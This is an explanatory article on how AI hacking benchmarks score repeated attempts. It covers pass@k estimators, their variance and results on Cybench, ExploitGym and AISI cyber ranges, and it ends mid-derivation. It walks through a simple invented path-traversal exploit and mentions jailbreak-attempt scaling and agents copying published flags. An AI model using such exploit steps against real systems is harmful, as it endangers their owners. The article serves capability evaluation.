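# Scoring repeated attempts in capture-the-flag and security benchmarks

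## How capture-the-flag tests of AI systems work

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer-security contest. Organisers build a program, file or website with a weakness, hide a secret string (the flag) that only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to reach, and give points to teams that submit the string. Universities, companies and government bodies run these contests to teach and measure hacking skill. AI developers and public institutes now use the format to test how well language models can hack, partly because a few lines of code can mark an attempt by comparing the submitted string with the correct one.

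An AI system may find the flag in one run of a task and miss it in the next. Its score therefore depends on how many runs the evaluators give it and how they combine the results, so two evaluators with the same records can publish quite different numbers.

### One task from prompt to flag

Suppose the task uses a small invented website, Parcel Desk, where customers download delivery receipts. The evaluators run the site on one isolated machine and the agent on another. The agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and read their output.

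The prompt gives the goal, to capture the flag on the server `parcels`, and lists a folder of starter files. The folder holds a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag, while the real flag exists only on the server. The agent can study the code, but it has to attack the running site to score. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) describe a web task with this arrangement in *Cybench*, a widely used set of capture-the-flag tasks.

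The model's first command prints the source code, which includes the function behind the download page. That function takes a file name from the web address and opens the file without checking which folder it is in. The model then requests an ordinary receipt to see what a normal reply looks like. Next it requests `../flag.txt`, which points to a file one folder up, and the server returns an error. The model adds another `../` to the front, and the server returns `flag{late-parcel-7c1e}`. The model submits that string, the checker finds a match, and the run scores 1. Any other string, or none, would have scored 0.

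Zhang and colleagues write this loop as three operations that repeat at every time step $t$:

$$r_t, a_t = \text{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \text{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \text{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

At each step, the model receives the agent's memory $m_t$ and produces a response $r_t$, which contains an action $a_t$, usually a command. The software runs the command, which changes the state of the machines from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and yields an output $o_t$. The software then adds the response and output to the memory for the next step. One 2024 agent's memory held only the original prompt and the last three responses and outputs, so a discovery from the first command could be missing from memory by the fifth unless the model kept copying it into the notes in its responses.

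An agent that never finds the flag could repeat this loop indefinitely, so evaluators set a budget. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a much harder benchmark, allowed two hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets its limits in tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) gives limits of 2.5 million tokens for easier tasks, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for simulated networks. An agent that runs out of budget fails, even if it was close to finding the flag.

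The verifier is whatever decides that a run succeeded. For Parcel Desk it is a string comparison. The *Cybench* verifier also searches the command output for the flag, so an agent can get credit for printing the flag without submitting it. Matching the string doesn't show how the agent got it, so a run may be a false solve, such as a lucky guess or a flag copied from a published solution. To catch false solves, somebody has to read the trajectory, which is the full record of commands, outputs and any visible reasoning.

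### Steps, submissions, attempts and passes

If a report says "the agent needed three tries", the tries could be steps, submissions, attempts or complete passes. A step is one command and its output. A submission is one candidate flag sent to the verifier. An attempt is one run on one task, from a fresh start to a solve, a stop or the end of the budget. A complete pass is one attempt on every task in the benchmark.

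On Parcel Desk, the agent's first request for the flag file failed, but this was one step in a successful attempt, and the agent could read the error and correct itself. A second attempt starts with clean machines and only the prompt in memory, so the agent cannot use what it learned in the first. In *ExploitGym*, the agent may ask for the target machine to be reset to a clean state partway through its work. This does not start a new attempt, because the agent keeps its memory.

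At the 2024 settings, one pass over the 40 tasks of *Cybench* consists of 40 attempts and at most 600 steps in total. It allows at most 40 submissions, because submitting an answer ended the attempt. Attempts have since become far longer. On *ExploitGym*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an average of 375 model calls per task, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worked for an average of 102 of the 120 minutes allowed.

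### Why identical attempts end differently

Two attempts with the same model, prompt, target and budget can differ from the first word. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early on can lead to a different first command and therefore different output from that command, which stays in the model's context and affects what it writes afterwards.

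The early choice of approach probably does the most damage. Say that Parcel Desk also has a login form, which looks promising and has no flaw. In 40% of attempts the agent starts with the download page, and in 90% of those it gets the flag. In the other 60% it starts with the login form and works its way back to the download page before the budget runs out only one time in ten. Its chance of success on a single attempt is then

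$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

Each attempt scores 1 or 0, so no single attempt shows this 42% chance. The chance depends on the budget as well as the model. A larger budget would raise it by giving the agent more time to abandon the login form.

The target also adds some randomness. Many of the programs in *ExploitGym* can run with a defence that shuffles the addresses of code and data in memory, so an exploit that guesses an address may work on one run and crash the program on the next. Some of its Linux kernel tasks involve data races, flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in time. If the agent has a time limit, a slow server or a slow model also reduces the number of steps it can take.

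Allowing repeated attempts can raise a model's score by more than ten percentage points. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. The scores differ because a model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on another.

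Successful attempts at the same task can differ a lot in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every attempt on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median was about 15 hours and $168. With a ten-hour limit, at least half of the attempts would have failed.

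### From contest puzzles to simulated networks

The oldest kind of benchmark reuses contest tasks. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from four competitions, in six categories that include cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. They graded difficulty by the time the first human team had needed, which ran from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints, and no model solved one that had taken the first humans more than 11 minutes. AI companies then adopted *Cybench* widely, as Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, note. (Their survey also covers quizzes on security knowledge and contests in which each side defends its own services while attacking the other's.)

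Those 2024 scores are out of date. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that the leading models perform strongly on many of the earlier benchmarks. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs per task.

A second kind of benchmark uses documented flaws in real software instead of invented ones. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 critical flaws in web applications, taken from the US government's public database. The agent succeeds by achieving any one of eight results rather than by finding a single flag. These results include making the site unresponsive, altering its database and logging in as the administrator, and a grading program beside the application checks for all eight. The agent receives a description of the flaw in the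 "one-day" setting but has to find the flaw itself in the "zero-day" setting. When the benchmark launched in March 2025, the best agents had a success rate of up to 13% with five attempts per task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had brought the reported figure to 90.0% by February 2026, according to the history of results in *CyberEvolver* (2026). That score is for version 1.0 of the benchmark. Later auditing found problems with the original grading, which versions 2.0 and 2.1 changed, so 90.0% may overstate the model's performance.

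*ExploitGym* is larger and harder, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent is given an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs code without permission. Each environment generates a fresh flag, and a second AI agent judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Four months later, OpenAI reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran its own model and published the best result at any effort setting, so the comparison with May is loose, but settings alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

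The third kind is the cyber range. AISI describes its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and flaws that experts arrange into a chain of attack, starting after an intruder has gained access. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, meaning stages of the attack rather than rounds of the agent's loop. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so most of the failed attempts still got through many steps.

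Zero Energy came next, with stronger defences and no planted route to the goal. The model had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for an administrator's account. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but in December 2026 it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

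The perfect record should be discounted somewhat. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports two caveats from AISI. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, which made the task easier than AISI intended. The network also had automated protection but nobody watching it or responding to alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-guarded company's network would be. Neither caveat explains much of the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

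### Three scores from one set of runs

Even a single evaluation can score success in more than one way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges (91%) "at least once", but gives an average success rate of 59% for a suite of longer scenarios. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the scenarios were harder.

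The table below shows how much such quantities can differ. An agent makes ten attempts on each of three invented tasks, with 1 marking a solve and 0 a failure.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

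All three rows have real counterparts: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

An evaluator can correctly score the same 30 attempts in three ways. To measure what the agent does dependably, the evaluator counts the tasks it solved on every attempt. Only A qualifies, so this score, usually written pass^10, is one task in three. To measure how often a single attempt works, the evaluator averages over all 30 attempts, which gives 13 successes, or 43% (pass@1). An evaluator worried about an attacker who can try again counts every task the agent solved at least once, which gives two in three (pass@10).

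Each numbered column is also a complete pass over this tiny benchmark. An evaluator with money for only one pass would have reported 33% in seven of the ten cases and 67% in the other three, and could never have reported the average of 43%.

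## Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in k attempts. Let p be its chance of success on a single attempt. The agent fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and, if every attempt starts fresh, fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. For one task, then,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The Parcel Desk agent, with p = 0.42, has a pass@2 of 0.66 and a pass@5 of 0.93.

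For a benchmark of T tasks, evaluators work out pass@k for each task and then take the mean:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right]$$

Pass@k has to be computed for each task before averaging across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that putting a pooled success rate into the formula generally gives a different quantity. For the three invented tasks A, B and C, the pooled rate of 43% would give a pass@5 of 0.94, even though the agent never solved C in ten attempts. Computing pass@5 for each task with the estimator described below, then averaging, gives 0.64.

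Nobody knows p. The evaluators have only n, the number of attempts they ran on a task, and c, the number that succeeded.

### Origin in code generation

Pass@k comes from research on programs that write programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into working code and tested it on a collection of 18,356 programs. Because test cases could show whether a program worked, the system could try one candidate after another. Its success rate was 25.6% when it used only the top translation of each line and 44.7% when it could search with a budget of 100 compilations. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) uses the same kind of measure on the same data. It reports the fraction of problems solved within a budget of B attempts, where each attempt consists of compiling a candidate and running the tests.

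The candidates in *SPoC* weren't independent. When one failed to compile, the system tried to locate the faulty line and concentrated on alternatives to it, so later candidates benefited from earlier failures. A success rate under a budget still makes sense for such a system, but the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k doesn't give that rate, because p changes from one candidate to the next.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) developed the version of pass@k that most evaluators now use. They credit Kulal and colleagues with the original measure, but they drew independent samples from a language model, Codex, and introduced a better way to estimate the score. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written programming problems, and a sample solves a problem if it passes all its tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2%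 with 100. Those results are now only of historical interest, but the method has spread to hacking tests with little change.

Large values of k can greatly raise the score on a problem that the model rarely solves. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" gives three sample problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Their pass@10 scores are about 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05. At k = 100, the score on the last problem rises to 0.39, although the model fails 199 out of 200 attempts on average.

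Pass@k also depends on the model's temperature setting. A higher temperature makes a language model pick less likely tokens more often, so its attempts vary more. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety helps when a single success is enough. An evaluator who tunes the temperature separately for each k is in effect scoring a different agent each time, and the formula no longer connects the scores.

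### Counting the groups without a success

Suppose evaluators have run ten attempts on a task and want to estimate pass@5. They can consider all 252 possible groups of five attempts, each of which is a five-attempt evaluation that might have happened. The estimate is the share of these groups that contain at least one success. This method is better than scoring only the first five attempts, which wastes half the data and makes the estimate depend on the order of the runs.

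It is easier to count the groups that contain none. With c successes there are n − c failures, and a group without a success must come entirely from these. The number of ways to choose k items from m is the binomial coefficient $\binom{m}{k}$, so $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ groups contain only failures. The estimate for the task is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

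If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success. The top coefficient is then zero and the estimate is 1.

If a task has one success in ten attempts, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50. With three successes in ten, only 21 groups contain no success. The other 231 contain at least one, so the estimate is 231/252, or 0.917.

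This estimator is unbiased. If the evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, with n new attempts each time, the average of their estimates would approach the true pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof. A group chosen before looking at any results, say attempts 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, contains five independent attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^5. The same is true of the other 251 groups. The estimator is the average of 252 quantities that all have this expected value, so it has the same expected value. The groups overlap and are not independent of each other, but the expected value of an average doesn't depend on independence.

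Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. Write q for 1 − p. The number of successes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of groups without a success, summed over each possible value s of c, is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{s=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{s}\binom{n-s}{k}\,p^s q^{n-s}$$

Now use the identity $\binom{n}{s}\binom{n-s}{k} = \binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{s}$. Both sides count the ways to pick s attempts as successes and k others as the failed group. The left side picks the successes first and the right side picks the failed group first. Substituting, and taking out a factor of q^k, gives

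$$q^k\sum_{s=0}^{n-k}\binom{n-k}{s}\,p^s q^{n-k-s} = q^k$$

The sum equals 1 because it adds the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts. Subtracting the result from 1 gives pass@k.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

A more obvious method is to substitute the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k. For one success in ten attempts, this plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, compared with 0.50 from counting groups. For three successes in ten, it is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832, compared with 0.917.

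To see where the difference comes from, write the share of groups without a success as a product:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-c-j}{n-j}$$

The probability that all k attempts fail can be calculated by drawing attempts one at a time without replacement. With three successes in ten attempts and k = 5, the first draw is a failure with probability 7/10. That leaves six failures among nine attempts, so the next probability is 6/9, followed by 5/8, 4/7 and 3/6. The product is 0.083. The plug-in estimate uses 7/10 for all five draws, which gives 0.168. This is like putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failed run can count more than once. Real retries are new runs, so the plug-in estimate overestimates the chance of failure.

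For a task with one success in ten attempts, the plug-in estimate of pass@5 is 0.41, which is exactly right if the true p is 0.1. The unbiased estimate of 0.50 is still preferable because ten attempts at such a task won't always produce one success. The table below lists the possible results when p is 0.1.

| Successes in ten | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate of pass@5 |
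|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 0.996 or more | 0.969 or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.410 | 0.349 |

About a third of the time, the agent fails all ten attempts and both methods give zero, which is far too low. The unbiased estimator compensates by giving more than 0.41 whenever at least one attempt succeeds. The plug-in estimate isn't high enough in those cases to offset the zeros, so it averages 0.35 overall.

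The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the pass@k estimate less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Substituting c/n for p therefore gives an estimate that is too low on average, even though the errors in c/n average to zero.

The plug-in estimate becomes less biased as n grows. For the same task, it averages 0.35 with 10 attempts, 0.38 with 25 and 0.40 with 50. If two groups tested the same agent, the one that could afford more attempts would therefore tend to publish the higher score. Chen and colleagues warn about this and note that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The unbiased estimator averages 0.41 with any number of attempts from five up.

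The difference matters when groups use different values of n. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a Python coding benchmark, notes that n varies widely in published results, citing a 2023 evaluation that used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models available through a paid interface. With the unbiased estimator, the two sets of scores would differ in precision, but neither set of models would have an advantage.

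The product form is also the right one for a computer. A program that calculates binomial coefficients from factorials runs into trouble at n = 200, because 200 factorial is about 8 × 10^374 and ordinary floating-point numbers stop near 10^308. In the product, every factor lies between 0 and 1 until the failures run out, and then a factor of zero makes the estimate 1, as it should. There is an equivalent product with one factor per success instead of one per draw:

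$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{i}\right)$$

This version is quicker to compute when successes are rare. For one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the product has one factor, 1 − 5/10, so the estimate is 0.50. If there are no successes, the product is empty and equals 1, so the estimate is zero.

### Why n must be at least k

The group-counting method fails if n is smaller than k, since nobody can pick a group of ten from five attempts. Walder and Karkhanis use a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950 to show that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists in this case.

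In the simplest case, with one attempt and k = 2, no estimator is unbiased for every success probability p. An estimator assigns a number a to a failure and b to a success, so its expected value is a(1 − p) + bp, which is linear in p. The true pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)^2 = 2p − p^2, which is quadratic, so the two can be equal at no more than two values of p. The evaluator doesn't know p, and so can't choose a and b to make them equal at its true value.

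The same argument applies whenever k is larger than n. With n attempts, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Two polynomials that agree for every p between 0 and 1 must have the same degree, so no estimator of pass@k can be unbiased in this case.

With five runs per task on its expert-level challenges, AISI could therefore compute an unbiased estimate of pass@5, but not of pass@10. People project scores beyond the number of runs they have, and the projections may be quite good, but they rely on an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks that the runs alone can't confirm.

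### How many runs are enough

When n = k, the estimator works but gives very little information about each task. The only group of k attempts is the full set, so a task scores 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. An agent that solves a task once in ten attempts gets the same pass@10 as an agent that solves it every time.

If evaluators make k attempts at a task and score it 1 when any attempt succeeds, one lucky run can decide the score. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, so that pass@10 is 0.40. With ten attempts, the evaluators will record 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%. This estimate is unbiased. Chen and colleagues attribute this original way of computing pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, but replaced it because of its high variance.

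The exact variance of the estimator for one task has a fairly simple form. Milletarì and Kundu derive it by asking how much two randomly chosen groups of k attempts overlap. If the groups share r attempts, they contain 2k − r different attempts between them, so the chance that both groups consist entirely of failures is (1 − p)^(2k − r). If they shared none, the chance would be (1 − p)^(2k). The variance averages the difference over all possible overlaps:

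$$\text{Var} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\left[(1-p)^{2k-r} - (1-p)^{2k}\right]$$

Here $w_r$ is the chance that the two groups share exactly r attempts, which is $\binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r}$ divided by $\binom{n}{k}$.

When n is much larger than k, most pairs of groups share one attempt or none, and the formula reduces to an approximation that Walder and Karkhanis derive:

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{k^2\,p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}{n}$$

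For the task with p = 0.1, where the true pass@5 is 0.41, the estimate from the exact formula has a standard deviation of 0.49 with 5 attempts, 0.33 with 10, 0.20 with 25 and 0.14 with 50. Averaging over many tasks reduces the standard deviation. On a benchmark with 40 such tasks, the overall score would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points with 5 attempts per task and about 2 with 50.

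This is close to the worst case. For a given k, the approximate variance is largest when p = 1/(2k), which is 0.1 for k = 5. The maximum is roughly 0.19 × k/n for k = 5, and the coefficient changes little for larger k. Precision therefore depends mainly on the ratio of n to k, and a sensible rule is to run several times as many attempts as the published k. At n = 5k, the standard deviation for the noisiest tasks is about 0.2.

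*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the same approximation but uses it to argue that pass@k is a stable score, suited to tracking a model's progress during training. This is only partly right. The paper compares pass@k with a single answer per question, so some of the improvement comes from running n attempts instead of one. A fairer comparison is with pass@1 from the same n attempts, whose variance is p(1 − p)/n. For k = 5, pass@5 has a lower variance than pass@1 on tasks that the agent solves more than about a third of the time. Below that its variance is higher, and at p = 0.1 it is about eleven times as large. Hard security tasks, which evaluators most want to know about, often fall in this lower range of p.

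Running enough attempts takes far longer for hacking tasks than for short programming problems. Fifty attempts on each of *ExploitGym*'s 898 tasks, at up to two hours each, could take 89,800 hours of agent time. Evaluators who can't run more attempts can choose a smaller k. With ten attempts on a task with p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.48 for pass@10 but 0.23 for pass@3, although pass@3 measures success within three attempts rather than ten.

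The variance formulas contain the unknown p, and evaluators usually substitute c/n for it. If the agent solves a task in all or none of its attempts, this substitution wrongly gives a variance of zero. Milletarì and Kundu caution that such a result doesn't establish that p is exactly 0 or 1. As the table shows, an agent with p = 0.1 fails all ten attempts in about a third of evaluations. Evaluators need a proper confidence interval or a Bayesian estimate in these cases.

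### Tests and steps are not attempts

The estimator accepts any two whole numbers for n and c, so it is easy to use the wrong ones. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in which n is the number of test cases for one submitted program and c is the number of those tests it passed.

For example, one program might pass 4 of 10 tests and another 2 of 5. Both pass 40% of their tests, and neither works. With the number of tests as n and the number passed as c, the pass@k formula for k = 5 gives 0.976 for the first program and 1.000 for the second. The second scores higher only because it has fewer tests: it failed just three, so any group of five must include a pass.

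Counting tests as attempts breaks the method. The tests all run on the same program, so their results depend on each other and don't show what a new attempt would produce. The formula also treats one success among the k as enough, but passing one test doesn't solve the task. The correct values for each program are n = 1 and c = 0, which give a pass@1 estimate of zero and no unbiased estimate of pass@5.

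Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents with eight attempts on each of ten tasks to see how large the error could be. They counted an attempt as a success if it passed at least 95% of its tests. The mistaken method gave pass@5 scores between 0.96 and 0.98, while the correct one gave scores between 0.00 and 0.13. The size of the gap depends on the simulation's setup, in which agents often pass many tests but seldom pass nearly all of them. The paper describes the mistake as current practice, but the faulty code it tests comes from its own evaluation framework, so the paper is weak evidence of how common the mistake is elsewhere.

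They also tested a real agent on five software-repair tasks. It passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests but fully solved only one task. Five tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows how much partial progress can exceed the share of tasks solved.

Capture-the-flag tasks seldom have test cases, but their steps can be mistaken for attempts in the same way. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Setting c = 22 and n = 32 would give a pass@2 of 0.91. The correct estimate is 0.53, because the model completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Comparing k with the number of attempts per task catches many of these errors. If an evaluation ran each task once but reports a pass@5, the n in its formula can't be the number of attempts.

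### Pass@k needs something to pick the winner

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeded, even if the agent cannot identify which one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score for the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. A user who wants one answer has no such oracle, so a system that produces 99 wrong answers and one right answer is not much help unless there is a way to tell them apart.

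"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports how much the method of choosing among samples matters for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. Submitting only the sample with the highest average token log-probability, a rough measure of the model's confidence, solved 44.5%. This selection method therefore gained about 7 percentage points over a single sample, while a perfect selector would have gained about 40.

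Selection methods have probably improved since 2021, so the size of the gap is out of date, but any selector that makes mistakes will still leave a gap. The details of the method also matter. When Chen and colleagues ranked samples by total rather than average log-probability, the result could be slightly worse than picking at random.

Repeated attempts are more useful in hacking than in writing code for a user, because the target's response often shows which attempt worked. For example, an attacker can see whether an exploit opened a command line on a server. An attacker who can keep trying without being locked out may therefore succeed at close to the full pass@k rate. But if an agent reports suspected flaws in a large program and a person has to check each report, a pass@100 of 90% could mean reading up to a hundred reports to find one real flaw.

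Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k when there are few possible answers. For this reason, Wang, Tian and colleagues use only a single answer on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing has a pass@10 of 94%. A long random flag rules out lucky guesses, but they can still succeed on a security question with a short list of plausible answers, such as which of four services has the flaw.

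## How scores rise with the number of attempts

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its chance of solving the task at least once is 40% in 10 attempts, 79% in 30 and 99% in 100. Each further attempt adds less because a success raises the score only if every earlier attempt failed. The first attempt adds 5 percentage points, the thirtieth about 1.1 and the hundredth 0.03.

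A benchmark's score would follow the same curve if every task had this 5% chance. Real benchmarks don't, because they mix tasks the agent solves nearly every time with tasks it almost never solves, and extra attempts make little difference to either.

### o1 on Cybench

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 model shortly before its release in December 2024. (The British institute is AISI under its earlier name.) For the *Cybench* part of the test, the American institute gave o1 and four older models ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The models are long out of date, but the institutes published a success rate for every task, so readers can see which tasks the extra solves came from.

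| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 27.5% |

Ten attempts raised o1's score by only 10.5 points. If o1 had a 34.5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its pass@10 would have been 1 − 0.655^10, or 98.5%.

The results for each task explain the difference. o1 solved 13 tasks on all ten attempts and 22 on none. It solved the other five, where retries could help, on four, three, three, one and one of the ten attempts. The average success rate across all tasks is 35.5%, one percentage point above the printed pass@1, so the table is slightly inconsistent. Applying the group-counting estimator to the per-task results gives a pass@2 of 37.8% and a pass@5 of 42.0%.

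On a task picked at random, o1's first attempt succeeded about 36% of the time. If that attempt failed, the next one succeeded only about 4% of the time, because most of the tasks o1 failed once were ones it always failed.

Difficulty for humans predicted much of this pattern. o1 solved all 12 tasks that the first human team had finished within 20 minutes, and it solved ten of them on every attempt. It solved half of the 12 tasks that had taken between 29 and 75 minutes, and none of the 16 that had taken longer.

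### Why two models can change places

In the same test, o1-preview scored slightly lower than the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at pass@1 but higher at pass@10. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had found a similar reversal a month earlier, when they tested the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks. The October version scored 26.5% at pass@1, compared with 25.8% for o1-preview, but 32.5% at pass@10, compared with 35.0% for o1-preview.

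A reversal like this is possible because the two scores measure different things. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that pass@k with a small k mostly tracks accuracy on a single attempt, while a large k tests whether the agent can ever solve the task. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance on every task. With one attempt per task, the first agent scores 50% and the second 30%. With ten attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second rises to about 97%.

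The reversals in the institutes' tests are too small to show a real difference of this kind. The December reversal depends on about two successful attempts out of 400 and one task out of 40, and the standard errors are 6.5 points or more. The October Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored about three points higher at pass@1 in December than in November, which is more than had separated it from o1-preview.

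### How the spread of difficulty shapes the curve

For a given pass@1, a benchmark's pass@k is highest when all its tasks are equally hard for the agent. It is lowest when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, because retries then add nothing. The table below compares these extremes with a case in between, using three invented benchmarks that each have a pass@1 of 20%.

| Chances of success per attempt | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
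|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Spread between 0 and 100%, with many near 0 | 50% | 71% | 84% |

In the last row, 32% of the tasks have a chance below 1%, and 18% have a chance below 0.1%. The agent keeps solving new tasks, but each new one takes more attempts. The unsolved share falls from 50% to 29% to 16%. It follows a power law, because each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by about the same factor, 0.56.

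Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found curves of roughly this type when they gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000 on one set of mathematics problems. Many of their curves fitted the formula

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

where a and b are constants for each model and benchmark, both negative when the score rises towards 100%. The fit was loose in places, especially on formal proofs, and no Pythia model solved a single problem in one set of competitive programming tasks.

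The power law looked odd because the failure rate on any single task should fall exponentially with more attempts, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests used in attempts to "jailbreak" models, meaning to get past their safety training. The failure rate did fall exponentially on each problem or request, and only the average over all of them followed a power law.

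The explanation is that the average comes to depend on the hardest tasks. After k attempts, the agent has probably solved the tasks whose chance p is well above 1/k and has probably not solved those whose chance is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. Suppose that near zero the density of tasks with chance p is $Cp^{b-1}$, for some positive constants C and b. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to $e^{-kp}$ wherever it matters, so the unsolved share is

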